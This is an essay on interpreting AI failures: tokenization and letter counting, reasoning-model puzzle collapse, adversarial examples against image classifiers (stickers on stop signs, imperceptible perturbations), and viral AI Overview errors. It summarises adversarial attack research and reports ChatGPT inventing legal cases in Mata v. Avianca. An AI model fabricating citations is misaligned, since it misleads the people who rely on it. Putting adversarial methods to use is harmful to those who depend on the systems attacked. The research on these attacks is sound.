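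The people in these experiments, however, got instructions, practice and feedback, whereas the models got only the sentences. Lampinen (2023) put several example sentences before each test question and gave the same task to Chinchilla, a later language model. Chinchilla did better than the people, even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results and found that people, too, were near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. Chinchilla's size probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the even larger GPT-3 had done no better than chance on the hard sentences without examples. Chinchilla may have learned more from the examples than what the task was, but people may also have learned more than that from their practice and feedback.

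A model that has to answer immediately can do only a limited amount of computation. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more to work with, much as pen and paper help a student. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can do the extra work internally, by repeating part of its computation a chosen number of times before it produces a word. In one test item, someone making small lamps from glow sticks and mason jars has to switch to larger jars because something is too big, and the model has to fill in what that is. After a few repetitions the model favored the nonsensical answer "jars", and after more it favored "glow sticks". The question and the trained model were the same both times, but a screenshot of the early answer could have spread online as an example of AI failure.

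Interference occurs when something else inside a model disrupts a working method. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network first memorized the answers to its training problems and then developed a general method. It still did badly on new problems until further training removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the method.

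In each of these cases, researchers changed or removed the suspected obstacle, or watched it disappear, and performance rose. Millière and Rathkopf add that the obstacle must also be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. In Hu and Frank's example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but handling them is part of arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into stories about real objects adds a demand that has nothing to do with arithmetic.

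### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

The most famous candidate for an auxiliary factor is the token. Most chatbots in 2024 answered that "strawberry" contains two r's, and people took this as a sign that they couldn't do what a small child can. But a language model doesn't receive letters. According to Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, GPT-4 splits the word like this:

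| Token | r's it contains |
|---|---|
| str | 1 |
| aw | 0 |
| berry | 2 |

Software replaces each token with an identification number, and the model uses that number to look up a long list of values that it learned in training. The identification number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the word has a double r. The model can learn this only from text that happens to show how words are spelled, and it has to learn it many times, because a capital letter, a space or a bracket can change how the word is split into tokens. Rabe and colleagues count 22 different tokens in a short list of variants of "strawberry".

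This explains how a model can write fluently about strawberries and still miscount the letters in the word. A four-year-old who can't read would also get the question wrong, and nobody would conclude that the child doesn't know what a strawberry is.

It also suggests testing whether the model improves when given the letters. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes a simple version. If a user asks ChatGPT to list the letters of "strawberry" in order and then asks how many times r appears in the list, it correctly answers three. In a more controlled test, Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on the same text in the same order, but built information about spelling into one model's tokens. The ordinary model answered two when asked about "strawberry", and the other answered three. On 2,450 counting questions, the spelling information raised accuracy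 from 12.6% to 27.4%.

So the tokens cause some of the errors, but the better model still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong. ChatGPT's success with the list also weakens the token explanation. It could produce the list only because it already had the spelling, so its original mistake can't have come simply from lacking it.

Researchers disagree about what else goes wrong. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word. A model might miss the double r inside "berry", fail to add up the r's from different tokens, or tend to answer zero or one because those are the right answers for most letters in most words. The study concluded that the main problem is counting itself and that tokens play no fundamental role. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*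 (2024) argues instead that tokens must be a key cause, because a model as large as GPT-4 should have enough layers to count to ten internally.

(People slip on this word as well. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), which found that GPT-4o often miscounted the r's in a list of 7,790 words, gives the tokens as "str", "raw" and "berry". Together they spell "strrawberry".)

Interference may also contribute. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models and found that their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Some almost always answered "1", while others spread their answers about evenly. The paper's explanation is that the models encode the relevant information early in processing and suppress it later. If that is right, the models have more of the information they need than their answers show.

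By January 2026, many models had improved on the original question, but Rabe and colleagues report that recent ones still got small variants wrong. One possible explanation is that companies had trained their models on the famous example. Models that work through a problem before answering have a more general solution, since they can spell the word out first. OpenAI's o1-preview, code-named "Strawberry", already answered the original question correctly in 2024, although it took about 22 seconds.

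### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a much more systematic set of failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could gradually enlarge, and a program checked every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

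On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero past a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began writing out less reasoning, although it had plenty of room left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but made an error after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11.

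The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the results, and people soon took a technical finding about puzzle size as a verdict on machine reasoning. The World of Weird Things blog post *when a chatbot becomes a chatgod* said that language models "can't actually reason and problem solve" and mocked the idea of future AI overlords that couldn't play the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues did write of "fundamental limitations", but they also warned that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning.

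Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which the chatbot Claude Opus mostly wrote. The paper pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple's researchers had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

Lawsen also attributed the failures to limits on answer length. At about 10 tokens a move, a model that can write 64,000 tokens reaches its limit at 12 or 13 disks. Some models had stopped early, with a note that continuing would make the answer too long. Lawsen then asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which would take over 300,000 tokens to list move by move. Several models wrote correct programs in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

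The objection about River Crossing was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, but noted that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onward. The objection about length is weaker. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,500 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, but suggested that the models stopped early to save space. However, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle came at around move 40, and stopping early would not explain an illegal move.

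They were also unimpressed by the programs. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are so well known that a model could probably reproduce one from its training data. They compared the situation to a math exam on which students must do integrals by hand. Software would give the right answers, but the teacher wants to know whether the students understand the method.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only puzzles that have a solution. The model solved cases with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat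 for three, where few sequences of moves work. It also had little trouble with boats for two, including in the three-pair puzzle that had defeated most of the models Apple tested, but because Gemini is a different model, this doesn't show why those models failed.

These results show that much of the River Crossing failure came from the test, while most of the Tower of Hanoi failure had other causes.

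That leaves open what the Tower of Hanoi failure consists of. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reproduced the collapse with randomly labeled disks, so that memorized solutions wouldn't help, and found that accuracy fell in the way that an accumulation of small random errors would predict. Suppose a solver gets each move right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of finishing is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

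- 5 disks: 0.99³¹ ≈ 73%
- 8 disks: 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8%
- 10 disks: 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.003%

A low, constant error rate per move would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning on a graph, though the solver is as good at move 900 as at move 1. But a constant rate doesn't fit all of Shojaee and colleagues' findings. Claude went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10, and such a low rate can't explain a failure after four moves of River Crossing.

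Newer models fail at higher levels of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle and found that GPT-5 Pro could solve most of them up to the fifth or sixth level of difficulty, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on the puzzles with many steps or constraints. Newer models still fail when problems are long enough. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models each solved 3 out of 100 problems at a depth of 127 and at most 1 out of 100 at a depth of 255. Letting them run code raised accuracy from about 1% to 88%.

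The purpose of the test determines whether using code removes an obstacle or hands the work to something else. A person who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi but loses track after 40 moves understands the puzzle in one reasonable sense. But if understanding means reliable performance, losing track is a relevant failure, and Apple's result counts against the models it tested.

### Can any failure be excused?

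The obvious objection to this approach is that a defender of machine understanding could always blame the tokens, the prompt or the time limit, so no failure would ever count against the machine. This would be the reverse of Pinker's position, on which avoiding blunders would not count in a machine's favor.

The claim that a performance limit caused a failure can be tested. If tokens or answer length caused it, removing that factor should restore performance, and if it doesn't, the explanation becomes less plausible. Gemini still failed at the Tower of Hanoi when it could give short answers, just as the chimpanzee Nim still failed to learn language when he could sign instead of speak.

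Firestone gives an example of a machine failure that performance limits don't explain. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-classifying networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The networks easily learned to tell whether shapes were touching, but on same-or-different questions they stayed at or near chance. For one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Limited visual acuity couldn't explain the failure, and the networks chose between the same two answers as the people. Nor did the task seem to depend on anything peculiar to humans, since ducklings and pigeons can do similar ones. Firestone concluded that these networks really did lack something that people have.

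A model's success after a hint does not prove that it has the ability being tested, because the hint may have given away the answer. The test is informative only if the model still needs that ability after receiving the hint. This was the worry about warning GPT-3 to expect nonsense, and it makes Lawsen's 15-disk programs less impressive than they look.

People can disagree about whether an error shows a limit of performance or a lack of ability. Webb and colleagues found that language models were good at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do badly without a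 tool for running code. They were explaining errors on an analogy test by difficulty with counting, which is the ability the strawberry question tests.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether a failure comes from the same parts of the system that produce its successes. If it comes from other parts, the demand that caused it is auxiliary for that system, even if people find that demand trivial. They think the most direct way to check is to look inside the model. Nanda and colleagues did this with a small network that only added numbers, but it is much harder with a chatbot, so most arguments that excuse a chatbot's failures still rely on changing the test and seeing what happens.

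## Adversarial examples and the view that machines see differently

Some researchers who study image classifiers think that in many errors, the classifier responded to a real pattern in the image that usually goes with the label it gave, and the answer looks insane only because people can't see the pattern. This explanation differs from blaming a limit of performance, which assumes that the machine was doing the same task as a person and something got in its way. The researchers' evidence comes from adversarial examples, which journalists have more often presented as proof that machines don't really see anything.

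### Ostriches, a gibbon and a stop sign

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that the classifier AlexNet labeled correctly and looked for very small changes that would make it mislabel them. They found such changes for every image they tried. One figure shows a column of altered photographs that look normal, all of which AlexNet labeled "ostrich". The researchers picked these examples at random, not for how funny the errors were.

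Random changes did much less damage than designed ones. When random noise made handwritten digits so murky that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Designed changes about a sixteenth as strong brought accuracy down to zero. Changes designed to fool one network also often fooled another trained on entirely different images, which would be odd if each network just had its own random flaws.

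The most famous example came a year later, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda and the classifier GoogLeNet labeled the result a gibbon. The two pictures look identical to a person. But Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that slightly rotating or resizing such a picture usually restores the right label, and that the added pattern is often too faint to alter any pixel on a monitor. They thought such a picture would almost certainly not fool a self-driving car's camera.

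Researchers disagreed about whether a real object could fool a classifier, since a camera sees it from changing angles. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), one team concluded that this would be difficult, and two others soon did it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes a stop sign with black and white stickers that made a classifier give the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 100% of images taken in a lab and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving vehicle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), the source of the turtle that passed for a rifle, reports that 3D-printed objects fooled a standard classifier from various angles and in different lighting.

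The stop sign experiment tested a classifier, not a car deciding whether to stop. A classifier labels an image it is given, whereas a car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a wider scene. A follow-up paper reported its result in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry fooled two standard detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), but only with large changes.

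Journalists often left these conditions out. A report on the public radio station KRWG said two stickers were enough "to make a self-driving car run a stop sign", though the reporter added that the researchers had known exactly how the classifier worked. *Hidden Messages Fool AI*, in Communications of the ACM, said tests had shown that autonomous vehicles "could be made to ignore stop signs". *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, a 2019 feature in Nature, opens with a car accelerating into a busy intersection because of four small rectangles on a stop sign, then acknowledges in the next paragraph that this "hasn't actually happened".

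### Why tiny changes add up

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three color values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that a high output means "gibbon" and a low one means "panda", and that nobody may change any input by more than a small amount ε. The output rises most if every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε. Each change then pushes the output in the same direction, and the total rise is

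ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of inputs. Let ε be 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level scale of brightness, and let m be 0.01. Each input then contributes only about 0.00004, but together they move the output by

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

If the classifier converts its output into a probability in the standard way, a shift of 5.9 can turn 95% confidence in "panda" into 95% confidence in "gibbon".

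Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large, random changes typically move the output by about 0.015, almost 400 times less. This is why a classifier can handle heavy noise and still fail on a change nobody can see. It also means ordinary testing will almost never find an adversarial example.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. After they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%, though people can still read such digits easily. They concluded that deep networks have the same weakness because they behave too much like linear classifiers, not because of anything peculiar to deep networks.

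The second part of this conclusion is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond as an image changes and found that their responses are unusually non-linear in the adversarial direction. The calculation shows how tiny changes can add up across many inputs, but it probably doesn't fully explain what happens in real networks, and theorists are still working on an explanation that does. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a mathematical case for the claim in its title about convolutional networks, which are common in computer vision.

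### A Potemkin village or a hidden pattern

Goodfellow and colleagues took the errors as evidence that classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared a classifier to a Potemkin village, which looks real only from the usual route. The blog post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* similarly describes good performance as a façade. This is Marcus and Davis's argument applied to vision, since anyone with the concept of a panda would still recognize one after an invisible change to the image. The argument is stronger here in one respect, because Marcus and Davis had to search for questions that GPT-3 got wrong, whereas Szegedy and colleagues could alter any image they chose so that a classifier got it wrong.

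But Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that training a network on altered digits as well as normal ones could reduce the problem. The network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it was still highly confident when it made mistakes, at 81.4% on average.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people. In their terms, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image x. If the label y is +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", the feature is useful when y × f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point toward the right label. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even after the most damaging small change allowed to each image. It is non-robust if such a change can make it point toward the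 wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a robust feature such as a tail over a non-robust one that predicts the label equally well.

Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and alter it imperceptibly so that a trained classifier labels it "cat".
2. File the altered photograph under "cat", although anyone can see that it shows a dog.
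3. Do the same to every photograph in the training set, choosing the new labels at random.
4. Train a new network on these photographs alone, and test it on normal photographs with correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It got 63.3% right. The researchers also ran a harder version in which all the images in a category received the same wrong label, so that every dog was labeled "cat", for example.

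| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, consistently wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the harder version, a network learned enough from the invisible patterns to label many normal photographs correctly. This result is more surprising because the network could have done perfectly in training by learning that "cat" means things that look like dogs, and it would then have gotten every normal photograph wrong.

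This would also explain why the same changes fool different networks. If the patterns are in the photographs, networks trained on similar photographs will tend to find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because people decided that these patterns shouldn't count.

One commentator, Eric Wallace, objected that the new network may have gained some of its knowledge from the classifier that supplied its labels, which had itself trained on correctly labeled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but replied that the network could only have gained that knowledge through the non-robust features, since everything people could see in the photographs matched a different label. Their reply seems logically sound to me.

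Their explanation doesn't cover every case, as they acknowledged. Another researcher had already built adversarial examples that don't use such features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular trained network. Researchers also disagree about the features themselves. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people do recognize, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test, whether a system could learn good general representations of images from non-robust features alone, and concludes that it could not.

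The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks both sides have overlooked the possibility that some of these features are artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself changed, but someone who knows about the Doppler effect can use the drop to estimate the train's speed. Non-robust features could similarly be useful to a classifier and still mislead anyone who took them for properties of dogs.

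The features could instead be real patterns that people can't perceive. Some animals have four kinds of color receptor and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that are invisible to most people. Buckner leaves the question open but suggests applying very different methods to the same data, since a feature that they all detect is less likely to be an artefact. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, but this is weak evidence of that kind because the networks are so similar to one another.

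The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is strong evidence that classifiers are responding to something, but much weaker evidence that they have the concept of a dog. A network that classifies 63.3% of photographs correctly after training on patterns people can't see has learned what tends to accompany the label "dog". A skeptic could say the objection was always that classifiers learn only such associations.

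### Whether people notice the patterns

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can work out what label a machine gave an adversarial image. Many of their images were abstract patterns that a classifier had confidently labeled as objects, such as a round golden blob labeled a bagel. In the first experiment, people saw each pattern with the machine's label and a random one, and they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, when chance was 50%. In a later experiment, people chose from a list of 48 labels to say what each image was. Zhou and Firestone reported that 90% of participants chose the machine's label more often than chance.

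That figure is easy to misread. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, noted that a person could count as agreeing after matching the machine on only 2 of the 48 images. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded people would have agreed with it too. They recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people chose the machine's label:

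| Images | Number of options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, with one random alternative | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 60% | 50% |

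Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from color and rough shape. One pattern, a bright orange curve, had the label "volcano", which is easy to pick from random alternatives but much harder to pick when the alternatives are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images with competitive options like these, people agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% for the same images with random options. The classifier had chosen from a thousand labels with over 99% confidence. On static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues generated themselves, people did no better than chance.

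Zhou and Firestone have a good explanation for some of the machine's strange labels. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without it looking like a real dog, but a classifier can't express this distinction because it has to pick a label from its list. This constraint is an auxiliary factor of the kind Firestone describes elsewhere, and it makes "bagel" a much less foolish label for a golden blob.

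It doesn't help with the panda, which looks nothing like a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could pick "gibbon" even with only two options, and suggested that the limits of human eyesight might be why. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, since networks also fail when an object's color or pose changes in ways people can easily see.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs and tested whether the changes affected people's judgments. Thirty-eight people saw images for about 63 milliseconds each and pressed a button to say, for example, whether each showed a cat or a dog. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps on a 256-level scale, which was enough to notice but too little to change what an unhurried person would say.

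Twenty-nine of 35 people identified cats and dogs less accurately in altered images than in clean ones. Any added pattern might have that effect, so the researchers also tested the same patterns upside down, and 22 of the 35 people did worse with the upright patterns than with the inverted ones. In another test, people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for photographs that showed neither, such as an airplane altered toward "dog". They chose the intended animal more often than chance.

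The effect generally disappeared when people could look for as long as they liked. Even with brief viewing, it was small. Dujmović and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by less than 10%. Visible changes can also hide parts of an image that people need to recognize it, and turning the pattern upside down doesn't fully rule this out.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelet, with one version altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and chose the more catlike one. With changes of only 2 brightness steps, the 389 participants chose the version that the alteration favored on 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable difference from the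 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that was not used to design the changes chose the favored version on 85.3% of trials.

This design was good at detecting a tiny influence because the omelet was the same in both versions and couldn't help anyone choose. When people had to classify a single altered image, they made few errors, even with changes eight times as large. So the study doesn't show that subtle alterations fool people the way they fool machines.

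It does show that the alterations are not just noise to people, since noise would not push their choices in the same direction as a network's. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If so, they differ largely in how much weight they give those patterns. A faint pattern that shifts people's choices by 2 percentage points can completely override the panda in a network's classification. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including that most of these networks learn only from still images, are trained only to classify, and lack the feedback connections found throughout the visual cortex.

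### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial examples still work. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) reviewed a decade of attacks and defenses and still described the problem as a huge risk for automated driving. Chatbots that accept images use a vision encoder to turn an image into numbers that the language model can process, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) found that this leaves them vulnerable to altered images too.

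Malik also found that defenses have improved. Models were substantially more robust when their vision encoder had already trained on altered images at a large scale, and this training mattered more than scale alone. When attackers altered images to make the models produce toxic text, the more robust models produced much less of it at every strength of attack Malik tried, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

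Adversarial examples have lasted much longer than most of the blunders that Marcus and Davis published. Someone who thinks classifiers never had the concept of a panda would expect this, because better training on the same kind of task wouldn't supply the concept. But Ilyas and colleagues also predicted that the problem would remain unless developers explicitly discouraged models from using non-robust features. Since both sides expected adversarial examples to persist, the fact that they have doesn't help much in deciding which side is right.

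## The view that viral failures are made for sharing

Szegedy and colleagues chose the pictures for their ostrich figure at random, but chatbot blunders usually become famous because someone finds an answer funny enough to post, and often because someone went looking for one. A person who asks a search engine how many rocks to eat each day already knows the answer. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) argues that such a person wants an absurd reply to show other people, so an absurd reply is in one sense correct.

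Advait Sarkar, of the University of Cambridge, developed this argument in a paper in late 2024. He calls the paper a humanistic essay, and it contains no survey or experiment. Two of the three errors in its title come from Google's AI Overviews, so that episode is a good test of the argument.

### Glue, rocks and fake screenshots

In mid-May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are summaries that a language model writes from web pages the search engine has found, and they appear above the ordinary results. Within about a week, people were posting screenshots of bad ones.

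An ordinary search, "cheese not sticking to pizza", led the Overview to suggest adding about an eighth of a cup of nontoxic glue to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the advice to a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier.

The advice to eat at least one small rock a day comes from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, which attributed it to geologists at UC Berkeley. The Overview instead cited *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), a repost on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company. ResFrac had shared the article because its photograph showed one of the company's advisers. The repost looks a lot like a news report, although it recommends hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream.

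Google mostly blamed the web pages in *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of that month. Practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and there was very little serious writing on the subject, a gap Google calls a "data void". The Overview had relied on one of the few pages that addressed the question. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, where jokes and real advice appear side by side.

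If Google is right, the web page was an auxiliary factor, since a model that summarizes search results may pass on advice it wouldn't otherwise give. Google could have checked this by asking the same model the same questions without the search results. But the page only partly excuses the failure, because recognizing that a page is a joke is part of understanding it.

Many of the screenshots were fake. Google said it had never returned the answers in circulation about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, or depression. The depression answer appeared to recommend jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, and The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) carries a correction because an earlier version treated it as real. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza, eat rocks* called the depression answer "particularly egregious", and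 Quartz presented it as real in the same article that quoted Google's complaint about fakes. The evidence that these answers were fake is mainly Google's word, and Google had an interest in saying so, although it did admit that the answers about glue and rocks were real.

Retellings could also make real answers sound worse than they were. One Overview recommended cleaning a washing machine with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", which can give off chlorine gas when mixed. In smaller type, it told users to clean with one and then the other. Live Science wrote that Google had reportedly told people to clean their washing machines with chlorine gas.

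### Two ways to be correct

Sarkar calls an answer superficially correct if it gives the right information, and discursively correct if it serves the conversation people want to have. "You should not eat any rocks" is superficially correct. But it disappoints someone who has read about the rock advice and wants to see it firsthand, because it gives them nothing to laugh at or post.

Sarkar argues that this can happen privately or publicly. One person may expect a silly answer and enjoy getting it. Once the example has spread, so many people try it for fun that it is safe to assume nearly everyone who types the question is joining in the joke. Sarkar guesses that the number of these people who needed advice about eating rocks was "probably zero". Google's remark that practically no one used to ask the question supports his guess.

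People who defend chatbots usually blame tokenization for the "strawberry" error or Reddit for the glue-on-pizza advice instead, or they find a context in which the answer would be right. For example, 9.11 is higher than 9.9 if both are software version numbers. Sarkar objects that these defenses all assume the user wanted the right information, and so imply that the user asked badly.

The joke also depends on the idea that someone might fall for it. Few people who share the glue answer would eat glue, but the answer is only worrying if someone else might. Sarkar thinks that everyone involved imagines a naive user who asks in earnest and believes the reply, much as a theater audience agrees to believe in a play. He speculates that people see a little of themselves in this user, since otherwise the joke would just be cruel.

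This view fits much of what happened with Google AI's advice to put glue in pizza. The best-documented person to follow the advice is Katie Notopoulos, who baked and ate a glue pizza for Business Insider's *Google AI said to put glue in pizza* (2024). She wrote there that "no one with three brain cells would actually do this".

The fake screenshots only partly fit this view. If people just want something to share, a fake will do as well as a real answer. But the fakes worked because readers took them as evidence of what Google's software does. The journalists who repeated them naively believed the screenshots were real.

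### Who gains from sharing

People who post AI failures get attention, which they can sometimes turn into money. The New York Times reported that social media users were trying to outdo one another with the most outlandish answers. News outlets get stories that are funny and easy to write. The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* pointed out that nobody outside Google knew how many searches had gone right, because those are "less funny to share on social media".

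Viral failures give critics an example that needs no explanation. 404 Media called the glue answer an "indictment" of Google's AI in an article that also accused Google of destroying its own search engine. Researchers benefit too, because a good example saves space in a paper and holds an audience's attention. Sarkar describes a workshop talk, supposedly about responsible AI, that was little more than screenshots of such failures with commentary.

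Sarkar suggests that laughing at AI together helps office workers manage their anxiety about it and feel still in control. The joke that an AI can't take your job if it can't spell "strawberry" has an obvious appeal to someone worried about their job. This explanation is plausible, but Sarkar infers it from posts and articles rather than from asking workers how they felt.

AI companies have the opposite incentive. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, the programmer Willison reports hearing that they use the term "screenshot attacks" internally for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. If so, they have a reason to fix famous errors first, as Marcus suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-3.

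Publicity can also keep an error going. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) describes a report that when someone asked Google how much glue to add to pizza, the AI Overview repeated the earlier advice and cited a Business Insider article mocking it. When Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue, no Overview appeared.

Sarkar considers whether viral errors now shape people's view of AI more than its real uses do, as war footage can shape how people see a distant war. He ends up doubting it, because he expects most people to distinguish a viral moment from the state of the technology. He thinks that saying otherwise may greatly overestimate how many are misled. He calls his expectation charitable, and the essay has no data to confirm it.

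### Users who ask in earnest

Sarkar's argument explains why the rock answer spread, but not why Google's software produced it. A question asked as a joke can still expose a real fault. Someone who holds a match under a smoke alarm already knows about the flame, but if the alarm stays silent, it has failed, and the person has learned something about what it would do in a real fire.

The fault matters more if similar questions come up in ordinary use. People rarely ask about eating rocks, but cheese does slide off pizza, and someone who searches for help with that may be serious. Almost anyone would ignore a suggestion as silly as glue, but the same fault, repeating a forum post without recognizing it as a joke, could produce bad advice that is harder to spot.

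The lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* shows what can happen when a false answer is plausible. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, but his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine". According to *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), he asked it for cases that supported his argument, then for more, and it made them up.

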